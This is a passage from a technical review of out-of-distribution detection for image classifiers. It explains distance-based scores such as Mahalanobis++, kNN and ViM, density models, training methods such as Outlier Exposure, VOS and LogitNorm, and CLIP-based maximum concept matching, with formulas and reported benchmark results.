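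Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vector, ‖h‖. In a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, almost all points lie at nearly the same distance from the origin. The lengths of SwinV2-B's real features varied widely, both between and within classes, and included many extreme values, whereas the lengths of artificial features drawn from the fitted Gaussians barely varied. The shared covariance also fitted poorly. On a measure of how far the variances of single classes depart from the shared variance, SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg model 0.05. The augreg model's feature lengths also behaved roughly as expected for a Gaussian.

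As a result, the SwinV2-B score partly measured feature length. Short feature vectors had small distances and long ones had large distances, whether or not the image was ID. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling only the OOD features. The detector rejected all of them at twice their original length and accepted all of them at half. It still accepted them when they were scaled to zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero vector. This is probably because the widely varying lengths inflate the covariance in directions that point away from the origin, so the origin no longer counts as far from the classes. Plain black or single-colour images often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, which explains why a Mahalanobis detector can accept them while rejecting a difficult photograph.

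Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector h to length one, using h/‖h‖, and then follows the four steps above, computing the means and the covariance from the rescaled vectors. On SwinV2-B, this lowered the variance measure from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also reduced the number of tests the detector failed on artificial images, such as noise, from 10 of 17 to none, where failing means accepting at least 10% of the images.

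Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets on 41 of Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers. Normalisation raised FPR95 by about three points on the augreg transformers, whose features already fit the Gaussian model and so needed little correction.

The lowest FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%, from ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network. Without normalisation, the same network had an FPR95 of 34.6%. Pretraining made an even larger difference. This version was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with around 21,000 classes, before its final training on the usual 1,000. A version without that pretraining had an FPR95 of 43.0% with the same score, although it also used smaller images. ImageNet-21k may well contain some of the supposedly unknown objects, so the gain could come partly from training on those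 objects and partly from better features in general.

### Distance to the nearest training images

K-nearest neighbours (kNN) drops the assumption that classes form elliptical clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test of normality to a classifier's features and found that no class followed a Gaussian distribution. Their detector compares a new image with individual training images:

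1. Compute the feature vectors of all training images, rescale each to length one, and store them.
2. Rescale the new image's feature vector in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
3. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest, rₖ, with a minus sign: S(x) = −rₖ(x).

For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbours are the training images with the highest cosine similarity. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less dependent on stray training images. Suppose one training image labelled "dog" shows a wolf. A new wolf image could lie at distance 0.1 from it and at 0.6 or more from every other training image. With k = 1 the new image scores −0.1 and is accepted as in-distribution, but with k = 50 it scores −0.6 or lower. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for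 CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

The distance rₖ also gives a crude estimate of density, since a large rₖ means that few training images lie near the new image. The estimate doesn't require the region of ID images to have any particular shape, so a class can consist of several separate clusters, such as cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side.

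This flexibility requires memory. The ResNet-50 features of all the ImageNet training images take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 25 megabytes for the means and covariance of the Mahalanobis score. An exact search also computes 1.28 million distances for each new image. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast similarity search, and note that approximate methods can search billions of stored images in milliseconds. Storing fewer images also helps, and NNGuide, a later method that multiplies the energy score by a nearest-neighbour score, needs only 1% of the ImageNet training features.

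On CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, kNN had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the original Mahalanobis score. The ranking varied by test set. Mahalanobis was much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). Sun and colleagues report that plain nearest-neighbour distance performs poorly on a standard classifier's features, and that the method works because the features are normalised and the classes are compact. When they trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, the FPR95 of kNN fell to 11.1%.

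On contrastively trained networks, kNN also beat SSD+, which measures Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.8 points on ImageNet. But in Müller and Hein's later study, which covers many more networks, Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 than kNN on all 44 models, including a contrastively trained ResNet-50 (44.5% against 47.0%). The two studies used different OOD datasets for ImageNet, and SSD+ groups the training images differently from Mahalanobis++, so the results don't settle whether kNN or Mahalanobis distance is better in general.

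### ViM: adding a residual to the logits

Distance scores ignore the classifier's output weights, which contain useful information about the classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines information from the features and the weights. It adds an artificial "unknown" class to the classifier and gives it a logit based on how unusual the features are.

It relies on the observation that training features mostly vary within a subspace that has fewer dimensions than the full feature space. The part of a feature vector that lies outside this subspace is its residual. In three dimensions, for example, the training points might form a thin, nearly flat sheet, and the residual of a new point would be its height above or below the sheet. The method has four steps:

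1. Shift the origin of feature space to a point o at which all logits are zero or as near to zero as possible, so that the bias b drops out of the calculation.
2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest overall. These are the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is one shifted training vector. They span the principal space.
3. Remove from the new image's shifted features the part that lies in the principal space, and take the length of what remains, ‖r(x)‖.
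4. Multiply this length by a constant α to obtain the virtual logit, append it to the ordinary logits, and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class indicates how likely the image is to be OOD.

The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length. Without it, the virtual logit could be too small to affect the softmax, or so large that the real classes would receive almost no probability.

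In an invented example, images of a dog and a wolf both have logits of 8 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for car. The dog image's features are close to the principal space, so its virtual logit is 6 and the virtual class gets a probability of 0.12. The wolf image's features have a larger residual, so its virtual logit is 9 and the virtual class gets a probability of 0.73.

The formula has a simpler equivalent. Wang and colleagues showed that ranking images by the virtual probability is the same as ranking them by

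S(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − α‖r(x)‖,

with higher values for ID images. The first term is the energy score, so ViM is the energy score with a penalty for unusual features.

The two parts of ViM's score compensate for each other's weaknesses. The residual doesn't depend on the classes, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out, and it uses feature information that the logits lose. Wang and colleagues found that the residual alone worked well on textures but less well on iNaturalist, whose plant and animal photographs differ from ImageNet classes in fine details. With BiT, a large convolutional network, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% for the best competing score.

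Fitting ViM takes one pass over the training images and an eigendecomposition. Afterwards, the detector needs only the constant α and a matrix of either the discarded or the retained directions. For 2,048 features and a principal space of 1,000 dimensions, the matrix has about two million entries, and the extra computation per image is about the same as for the classifier's output layer. ViM therefore uses far less memory than kNN.

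### How the distance scores compare

The table gives the average FPR95 that Müller and Hein measured over their 44 ImageNet models. The near-OOD column averages over two datasets, including NINCO, and the far-OOD column averages over three.

| Score | All five datasets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| kNN | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
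| NNGuide | 44.8% | 63.9% | 32.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |

Mahalanobis++ beats ViM by seven points overall and is the best tested method on 30 of the 44 models. For most of the other distance scores, the advantage over MSP comes from far-OOD images. On near-OOD images, kNN is worse than MSP, and ViM is only about three points better. A wolf's features, for example, probably lie close to those of some dogs, so a detector that only flags images in empty regions of feature space will miss it. Even Mahalanobis++ accepts more than half of the near-OOD images at the usual threshold.

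ViM also fails on particular networks, which its average doesn't show. On NINCO with SwinV2-B, plain energy had an FPR95 of 38.3% and ViM had 50.4%, so adding the residual made detection worse. ViM computes the residual from features without normalizing their length, so irregular lengths may distort it as they distort the original Mahalanobis score.

All these detectors are image-only, but some of the networks had learned from text. Three of the 44 were vision transformers pretrained with CLIP on two billion image-text pairs, and a fourth came from SigLIP, a similar model. All four were then trained further on ImageNet labels, so their results don't apply directly to unmodified CLIP features. Captions were not necessary for good distance-based detection in these tests. With Mahalanobis++, the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16 had an FPR95 of 35.8% on NINCO, within the range of 31.6% to 45.9% for four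 networks with the same architecture and ImageNet-21k pretraining. The best CLIP-pretrained model, a much larger transformer, reached 23.7%, while the ConvNeXtV2-L, which was trained without text, reached 18.4%.

### Sparse features as class templates

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) also use a typical pattern for each class, but they first transform the features. They argue that a dense feature vector mixes many visual properties in the same entries, so two images can be close in distance without sharing the properties that matter. To separate these properties, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each feature vector by a few active units out of a large set.

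Their detector works on the 768 numbers with which a ViT-B/16 summarises an image:

1. Train the autoencoder on the ImageNet training images. It expands the 768 numbers to 7,680 units, sets all but the 128 largest activations to zero, and tries to reconstruct the original vector from those that remain.
2. Average the activations over the training images of each class. This gives one activation profile per class.
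3. For a new image, take the profile of the class that the classifier predicts and select the 15% of units with the highest averages.
4. Rescale the profile and the image's activations on these units so that each set adds up to one. Call the results Q and P, and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ). A high value means OOD.

With only three units, the dog profile might be Q = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). A new dog with P = (0.68, 0.21, 0.11) has a divergence of about 0.001, while a wolf with P = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a divergence of about 0.23 because it activates the same units in different proportions.

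Oh and colleagues observed this pattern in real data. Some iNaturalist photographs that the classifier labelled as plant pots activated the plant-pot units and hardly activated those of an unrelated class, but their activations were weaker and more evenly spread than those of genuine plant pots. Rescaling the activations to sum to one removes the difference in strength and leaves the difference in proportions, much as Mahalanobis++ removes a feature vector's length and keeps its direction.

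The sparse method had an average FPR95 of 41.0% on the same five OOD datasets that Müller and Hein used, compared with 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis, 47.0% for ViM and 47.4% for kNN. Oh and colleagues describe 41.0% as the best average among the compared methods, but their main comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++. In a separate test on the same network, their figures average 39.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 40.3% for its relative version. The sparse method was better than both on two of the five datasets. Tuning improved its results somewhat, because the reported numbers of units and active units were those that gave the lowest FPR95 in a search on this benchmark.

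Results in other tests were mixed. With a Swin transformer, the new method was slightly ahead of relative Mahalanobis, 43.6% to 43.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, ViM did better, 40.2% to 45.4%. The new method's way of comparing sparse profiles improved on ordinary distances between the same profiles, which gave 44.8% (Euclidean) and 57.5% (cosine) on ImageNet. Training the autoencoder took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Oh and colleagues did not determine which visual property each unit represents, so it is unclear whether a user could tell from the units why the detector rejected an image.

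### Density models and their failure on simple images

A more ambitious approach trains a generative model, usually without class labels, to estimate a probability density p(x) that is high on the training images. Autoregressive models predict each pixel from the previous ones, and normalising flows convert an image into Gaussian noise by a series of reversible steps. Both can compute log p(x) exactly, so it could be used directly as the score. A model that has learned what CIFAR-10 images look like should assign low density to anything else.

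In practice, out-of-distribution images can receive higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images. The model gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10's own test images, so a detector based on this likelihood would do worse than guessing. A model trained on SVHN, however, gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

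Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the spread of pixel values. SVHN images have roughly the same average colour as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it. As a simplification, suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 independent pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. The expected log-density per value is then a constant minus half the average squared value. The average squared value is 1 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.25 for images with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, so the second group's expected log-density is higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 over the whole image.

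The failure can therefore occur even when a model has learned its training distribution perfectly. In this simplified model, the most probable image is uniform grey, with every value at the mean, but a random sample would almost never look like it. Nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the mean, where the density at any one point is low but there are vastly more points than near the mean. A high density doesn't imply that an image is typical of the training data, so some detectors reject images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

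Another explanation is that the models learn a great deal about images in general and little about which objects appear in CIFAR-10. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that likelihood closely follows an image's complexity. Smooth pictures get high likelihoods whatever they show, because their pixels are easy to predict. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argued in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows mostly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which natural images of all kinds share.

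One reply is to subtract the general part. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model p₀ on copies of the training images with randomly altered pixels. The alterations destroy much of the object but preserve the general statistics of the background. The score is

S(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

If both models assign a high probability to a smooth house number, the two terms largely cancel. An image scores high only if it is more probable under the model trained on intact objects than under the background model. The ratio greatly improved detection where likelihood alone had failed, but it depends on how much the training images for p₀ are altered. Too little alteration makes the two models nearly identical, and too much leaves a background model that no longer matches the images. Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model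 with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. Their correction offsets the advantage of simple images by the number of bits that the compressor saves on them.

Relative Mahalanobis applies the same subtraction to features instead of pixels. Features help because a classifier has already removed much of the variation unrelated to its classes, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows also detect OOD images better when trained on features from a pretrained network. But a more flexible density model of the features does not always detect OOD images better. In Müller and Hein's tests, a Gaussian mixture model fitted to normalised features had an average FPR95 of 56.3% across the 44 networks, which was worse than MSP and more than 21 points higher than Mahalanobis++, which uses a single covariance for all classes.

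## Training an image-only detector

Post hoc scores can use only the features that a network learned for classification. A user who can train or fine-tune the network can add a detection objective to the loss. The most direct way is to train on outlier images as well.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure in 2018. Training uses labelled ID images (x, y) together with outlier images x′, which need no labels, and minimizes

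L = E[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)],

where E denotes an average over images and K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction, and it is lowest when every class gets probability 1/K. If the network gives a brick wall the probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), this term is 2.63, whereas equal probabilities bring it down to 1.10. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detector uses MSP in the usual way.

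In the original experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned copies of trained classifiers with outliers, in most cases for ten passes through the data. For small pictures, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, with any images that also appear in CIFAR removed. For larger pictures, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, without the images in the standard 1,000-class set. The table gives the average AUROC over several OOD test sets.

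| Known classes | Source of outliers | MSP | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet, 22,000 classes | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet, 22,000 classes | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The training outliers did not have to resemble the OOD test images. Training the house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. Outlier Exposure also partly fixed density models. One model trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%. Fine-tuning it with a loss that pushed the likelihood of outliers below that of ID images raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

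But the outliers have to be realistic and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of ID images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce artificial pictures, raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further fine-tuning with real outliers raised it to 97.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with outliers from 30, and further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images gave almost the same results as using all of them. Giving more weight to difficult outliers helped on the hardest test images but slightly hurt the detection of noise.

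Li and colleagues also conclude that methods that use outliers generally perform better than those that don't, but are sensitive to the choice of outliers. As with ImageNet-21k pretraining, some of the advantage may come from overlap, because removing duplicate files leaves other pictures of the same objects in the collection. The user has to find a suitable collection and remove all images of the known classes from it. Some methods that use text avoid this work by describing the outliers in words.

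### Outliers made from features

Another way to avoid collecting outlier images is to generate points in feature space. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis), use the same Gaussian model as the Mahalanobis score, but fit it repeatedly during training:

1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, and compute the class means and a shared covariance from them.
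2. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density. This is a virtual outlier v.
3. Pass v through the output layer to get its logits, and compute its energy E(v), which should be higher for outliers than for ID images.
4. Convert energies into probabilities of being ID, p(ID) = 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))), where φ is a small network that trains along with the classifier.
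5. Add to the classification loss a weighted term that averages −log p(ID) over ID images and −log(1 − p(ID)) over virtual outliers.

At test time, p(ID) is the score. The virtual outliers lie close to the known classes. In a Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the least likely of 10,000 points is typically less than 10% greater than the distance to an average point. The network therefore learns a tight boundary around each class. If the outliers were images of brick walls, the boundary could lie anywhere in the wide gap between them and the known classes.

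On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9% over six OOD datasets, compared with 33.0% for the energy score without special training. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.7%. Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which locate and label each object in a picture. With 20 known object classes, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for energy and 90.2% for Outlier Exposure with real images. Replacing the fitted outliers with random Gaussian noise gave an AUROC of 86.0%, so nearly half of the gain over energy did not depend on sampling at the edges of the classes.

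Treating the outliers as one more class raised FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3% in VOS, and Hendrycks and colleagues also found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive.

Because VOS relies on the Gaussian model, it has the same weaknesses. Points sampled at the edge of the dog cluster do not help if the network places wolves in the middle of it.

### Rotated copies as negatives

CSI (contrasting shifted instances) makes its outliers by altering ID images and needs no class labels. It builds on contrastive learning, which uses the same kind of loss as CLIP but pairs images with images. Contrastive learning usually makes two random variants of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It then trains the model to give the two variants similar embeddings that differ from those of all other photographs.

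Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated them as different images from the original. To push an upright dog away from a sideways one, the network has to learn how dogs normally appear, including details that it could ignore when telling one photograph from another. An extra output layer also learns to predict the rotation. The basic score is

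S(x) = maxₘ cos(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where z is the embedding and xₘ runs over the training images. An ID image should have a close neighbour and a long embedding. The full score adds up this quantity over the four rotations, after rescaling, and also includes the output for the correct rotation.

Tack and colleagues tested CSI with each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the only known class and the other nine as OOD. The mean AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method and 87.9% for ordinary contrastive learning. Training the model to give rotated copies of an image similar features gave only 76.5%. A simple classifier using the learned features was 90.2% accurate with CSI and 90.5% without it, so features can become much better for detection without becoming better for classification.

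The method depends on choosing an alteration that makes an image abnormal. Rotation works for dogs and cars, but rotated fabric still looks normal. On textures, CSI with rotation did worse than ordinary contrastive learning, and Gaussian noise worked better than rotation. A user therefore has to know something about the images in advance, even though the method requires no outliers.

### Controlling the length of the logits

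LogitNorm changes only the classification loss. A vector of logits f has a direction and a length, ‖f‖. Multiplying f by a number greater than one keeps the predicted class but raises its softmax probability. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.67, and tripling them to (6, 3, 0) raises it to 0.95. If the first class is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.05, although the classification is no better.

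Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by lengthening the logits of images that it already classifies correctly. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the average length kept growing during training, for OOD images as well as ID images. Their remedy is to divide the logits by their length before computing the loss:

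L = −log [exp(f_y/(τ‖f‖)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/(τ‖f‖))].

Training can now lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The temperature τ must be small because normalised logits cannot differ by more than 2/τ. With ten classes and τ = 1, even a perfect prediction has a loss of at least 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which they tuned using random noise as stand-in outliers. At test time, the detector applies MSP to the unnormalised logits.

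This reduced the average FPR95 of MSP from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 varied widely by test set. FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% against crops of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% against Places365. The averages also include a resized version of LSUN. Tack and colleagues had found that artifacts in the commonly used resized files made them easy to detect. With corrected files, the AUROC of CSI fell from 97.5% to 90.3%.

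### Grouping a large set of classes

Detection becomes much harder as the number of classes grows. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000. They reasoned that it is easier to decide whether an image shows any animal than to compare it with hundreds of animal classes.

MOS (minimum others score) divides the classes into groups and gives each group its own softmax, with an additional category called "others". A husky has the label "husky" in the animal group and "others" in every other group. Each training image therefore serves as an outlier for the groups it does not belong to, and the user needs no outside images. The score is

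S(x) = −minₖ pₖ(others | x),

where k runs over the groups. An ID image should have a low "others" probability in its own group, while an OOD image should have a high one everywhere.

With a large convolutional network on ImageNet, MOS had an average FPR95 of 40.0%, compared with 54.3% for the best competing score and 71.0% for energy. On textures it did worse than that competitor, 60.4% to 49.7%. The other test sets contained plants and outdoor scenes. A wolf would be a harder test, because the animal group's "others" category is trained only on images of non-animals, so the detector may find that the wolf fits the animal group well enough to accept it as in-distribution.

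By default, MOS takes its class groups from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. MOS still counts as image-only because it has no text encoder and never compares an image with a word, but the meanings of the class names affect its training. Huang and Li also describe a version that groups classes by the similarity of their image features, which removes this dependence.

### Training when the features are already good

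Most of these experiments used fairly small networks, and the competing scores were weak by current standards. Today, a user would more likely start from an encoder pretrained on a very large image collection. Ordinary fine-tuning can then damage features that were useful for detection.

In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions. They chose it after comparing several encoders, including CLIP, without fine-tuning them. The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet as the ID set and kNN as the score.

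| Version of DINOv2 | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.0% | 42.8% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.7% | 43.3% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Feature experts and adapted Mixup | 2.7% | 24.3% | 17.4% | 18.6% | 17.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet labels raised classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% but worsened detection on three of the four OOD sets. On Places and SUN, two collections of scenes, the error rate rose by less than half a point, which could be chance. On iNaturalist it nearly doubled, though from a very low level. Detection on Textures improved enough to lower the average FPR95 slightly, but the average AUROC fell from 92.7% to 92.2%. Detection with MSP worsened more, with the average FPR95 rising from 40.9% to 48.1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the worse detection to a loss of general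 features. That fits the result on iNaturalist, where the plant details that reveal an unknown species may be of little use for telling ImageNet's classes apart.

Their remedy, the mixture of feature experts, extends the idea behind MOS from the loss to the network itself:

1. Divide the classes into groups, starting from WordNet and then adjusting the groups by clustering the average image features of the classes.
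2. Replace the last block of the transformer with several copies of it, the experts, and assign one group to each.
3. Train a router, a single linear layer, to send each image to the expert for its group.
4. Train each expert to distinguish the classes in its group from one another and from a category for everything else, with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the group.
5. At test time, send the image to one expert and compute the kNN score from that expert's features.

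Each expert handles only part of the label set, so learning to separate dog breeds interferes less with the features for furniture. The experts alone lowered the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%. Grouping by image features instead of WordNet gave 26.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from using the labels' meanings.

The rest of the improvement came from an adapted form of Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Zhao and colleagues blend less for classes that the network already recognises well, and they constrain the length of the feature vectors. This gave 23.9% on its own and 17.0% together with the experts. Without the length constraint, Mixup gave 30.4%, which is worse than no fine-tuning. Without the adjustment for each class, it gave 25.0%, so most of the benefit of the adapted Mixup came from controlling the length, as in LogitNorm.

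Specialised training can therefore still beat a post hoc score on a strong encoder, but the size of the advantage is uncertain and depends on the comparison. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the older method, MOS, had an average FPR95 of 26.4% on DINOv2, only two points better than kNN after ordinary fine-tuning. On a network pretrained on ImageNet alone, MOS was slightly worse than kNN (39.6% against 38.0%). Their 12-point gain is also relative to kNN, which Mahalanobis++ consistently beat in Müller and Hein's tests, so a better post hoc score might recover some of the gain without any training. Zhao and colleagues' main results also leave out near-OOD sets such as NINCO.

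### What the user has to supply

All of these methods require ID images, and all but CSI in its basic form require a label for each image. Their training computation varies widely. MOS trained only the output layer of an existing network, for 20,000 steps. Wei and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for 200 passes through the data, and Zhao and colleagues trained for 40 passes over ImageNet on eight graphics cards.

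Much of this work has to be repeated when the classes change. Suppose the user of the dog, cat and car classifier wants to add wolves as a known class. With Outlier Exposure, the network may have learned to give wolves uniform predictions, so the user has to remove wolves from the outliers, label some wolf photographs and train again. VOS needs a new Gaussian and a new boundary, and in MOS every wolf photograph needs a label in every group. With kNN on an encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned, the user only has to add the features of some wolf photographs to the stored set.

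## Class names as reference points: maximum concept matching

In maximum concept matching (MCM), Ming and colleagues use the text embedding of each class name as the prototype of that class, much as a Mahalanobis detector uses the average of many dog photographs. The method begins with CLIP's zero-shot classification. The detector embeds a prompt for each of the K class names once, computes the cosine similarity sₖ(x) = cos(v, tₖ) between the image embedding v and each text embedding tₖ, and applies a softmax at temperature τ. Two steps follow:

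1. Take the largest probability as the score: S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ).
2. Accept the image if S(x) ≥ λ, and assign it to the class with the highest similarity.

The formula is the same as for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but with cosine similarities instead of logits. Ming and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1 in most experiments, although CLIP learned a temperature of 0.01.

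Computing the score requires no ID images, but setting the threshold requires a sample of them. The score always exceeds 1/K, and at τ = 1 it stays very close to that value. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an extension of the method, used a threshold of 0.0178 in one test with 60 classes, where 1/K is 0.0167. A threshold chosen for one list of names therefore won't work for a list of a different length, and the user has to set it again after adding a class.

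The table shows two invented images and a list of three names.

| Image | Dog | Cat | Car | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.351 | 0.997 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.347 | 0.982 |

The wolf fits every name worse than the dog does, but it scores almost as high because the softmax only compares the listed names with one another, and "cat" and "car" fit a wolf even worse than "dog" does. A threshold of 0.349 at τ = 1, or 0.99 at τ = 0.01, would separate these two images. But a dog photographed from behind might have similarities of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.19, which would give it scores of 0.344 and 0.952, below the wolf at both temperatures.

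### Why the softmax helps

In an ordinary classifier, the softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and scores that keep it, such as energy, often detect OOD images better. With CLIP and a large label set, applying the softmax improves detection instead. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with the largest cosine similarity alone, using CLIP-B/16 and averaging FPR95 over iNaturalist, Textures and the two scene collections SUN and Places.

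| Known classes | Largest cosine similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford Pets | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08% | 42.74% |

They explain that the training loss of an ordinary classifier pushes the logit of the correct class far above the others, so the logits are already well separated, and the softmax exaggerates the differences. CLIP's similarities between images and class names mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and an OOD image has nearly the same similarity to every name. An ID image's highest similarity may be no higher than an OOD image's, but it stands out more from the ID image's other similarities.

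A first-order approximation makes this clearer. When the similarities differ by much less than τ, the score is roughly

S(x) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (s_max − s̄)/τ),

where s_max is the image's highest similarity and s̄ is its average over all K names. At τ = 1, MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best name rises above the average name. This margin is 0.053 for the dog in the example and 0.040 for the wolf. Anything that raises an image's similarity to all names equally cancels out. The softmax discards the overall level here too, but on a list as varied as ImageNet's the level seems to be mostly noise.

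The approximation also suggests why MCM does worse than the plain cosine on Oxford Pets. A photograph of a pet probably resembles every name on a list of pet breeds more than a photograph of a kitchen does, and subtracting the average similarity removes that evidence.

CLIP's own logits are the similarities divided by 0.01, so using τ = 1 is equivalent to dividing those logits by 100. ODIN flattens an ordinary classifier's logits in the same way and for a similar reason. At τ = 0.01, the score depends mainly on the closest competitor, so similar breed names cause the same problem for MCM as for MSP. At τ = 1, with 1,000 names, one close competitor hardly changes the average. The margin over the runner-up is a poor signal. When Ming and colleagues used it alone as the score, FPR95 on ImageNet-1k was 89.2%. They found that MCM performed similarly at all temperatures between 0.5 and 100.

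### The theorem and its numerical check

Ming and colleagues also give a formal guarantee. Let b(x) be an image's second-highest similarity. They assume that for every OOD image

(1/(K − 1)) · Σᵢ [b(x) − sᵢ(x)] < δ,

where the sum runs over all names except the best match and δ is a small constant. In words, the names that don't come first all fit about equally well. Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ₀ the threshold for the largest cosine similarity alone. The theorem states that MCM accepts no more OOD images than the plain cosine does at any temperature above

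T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − b) / (Kλ − 1).

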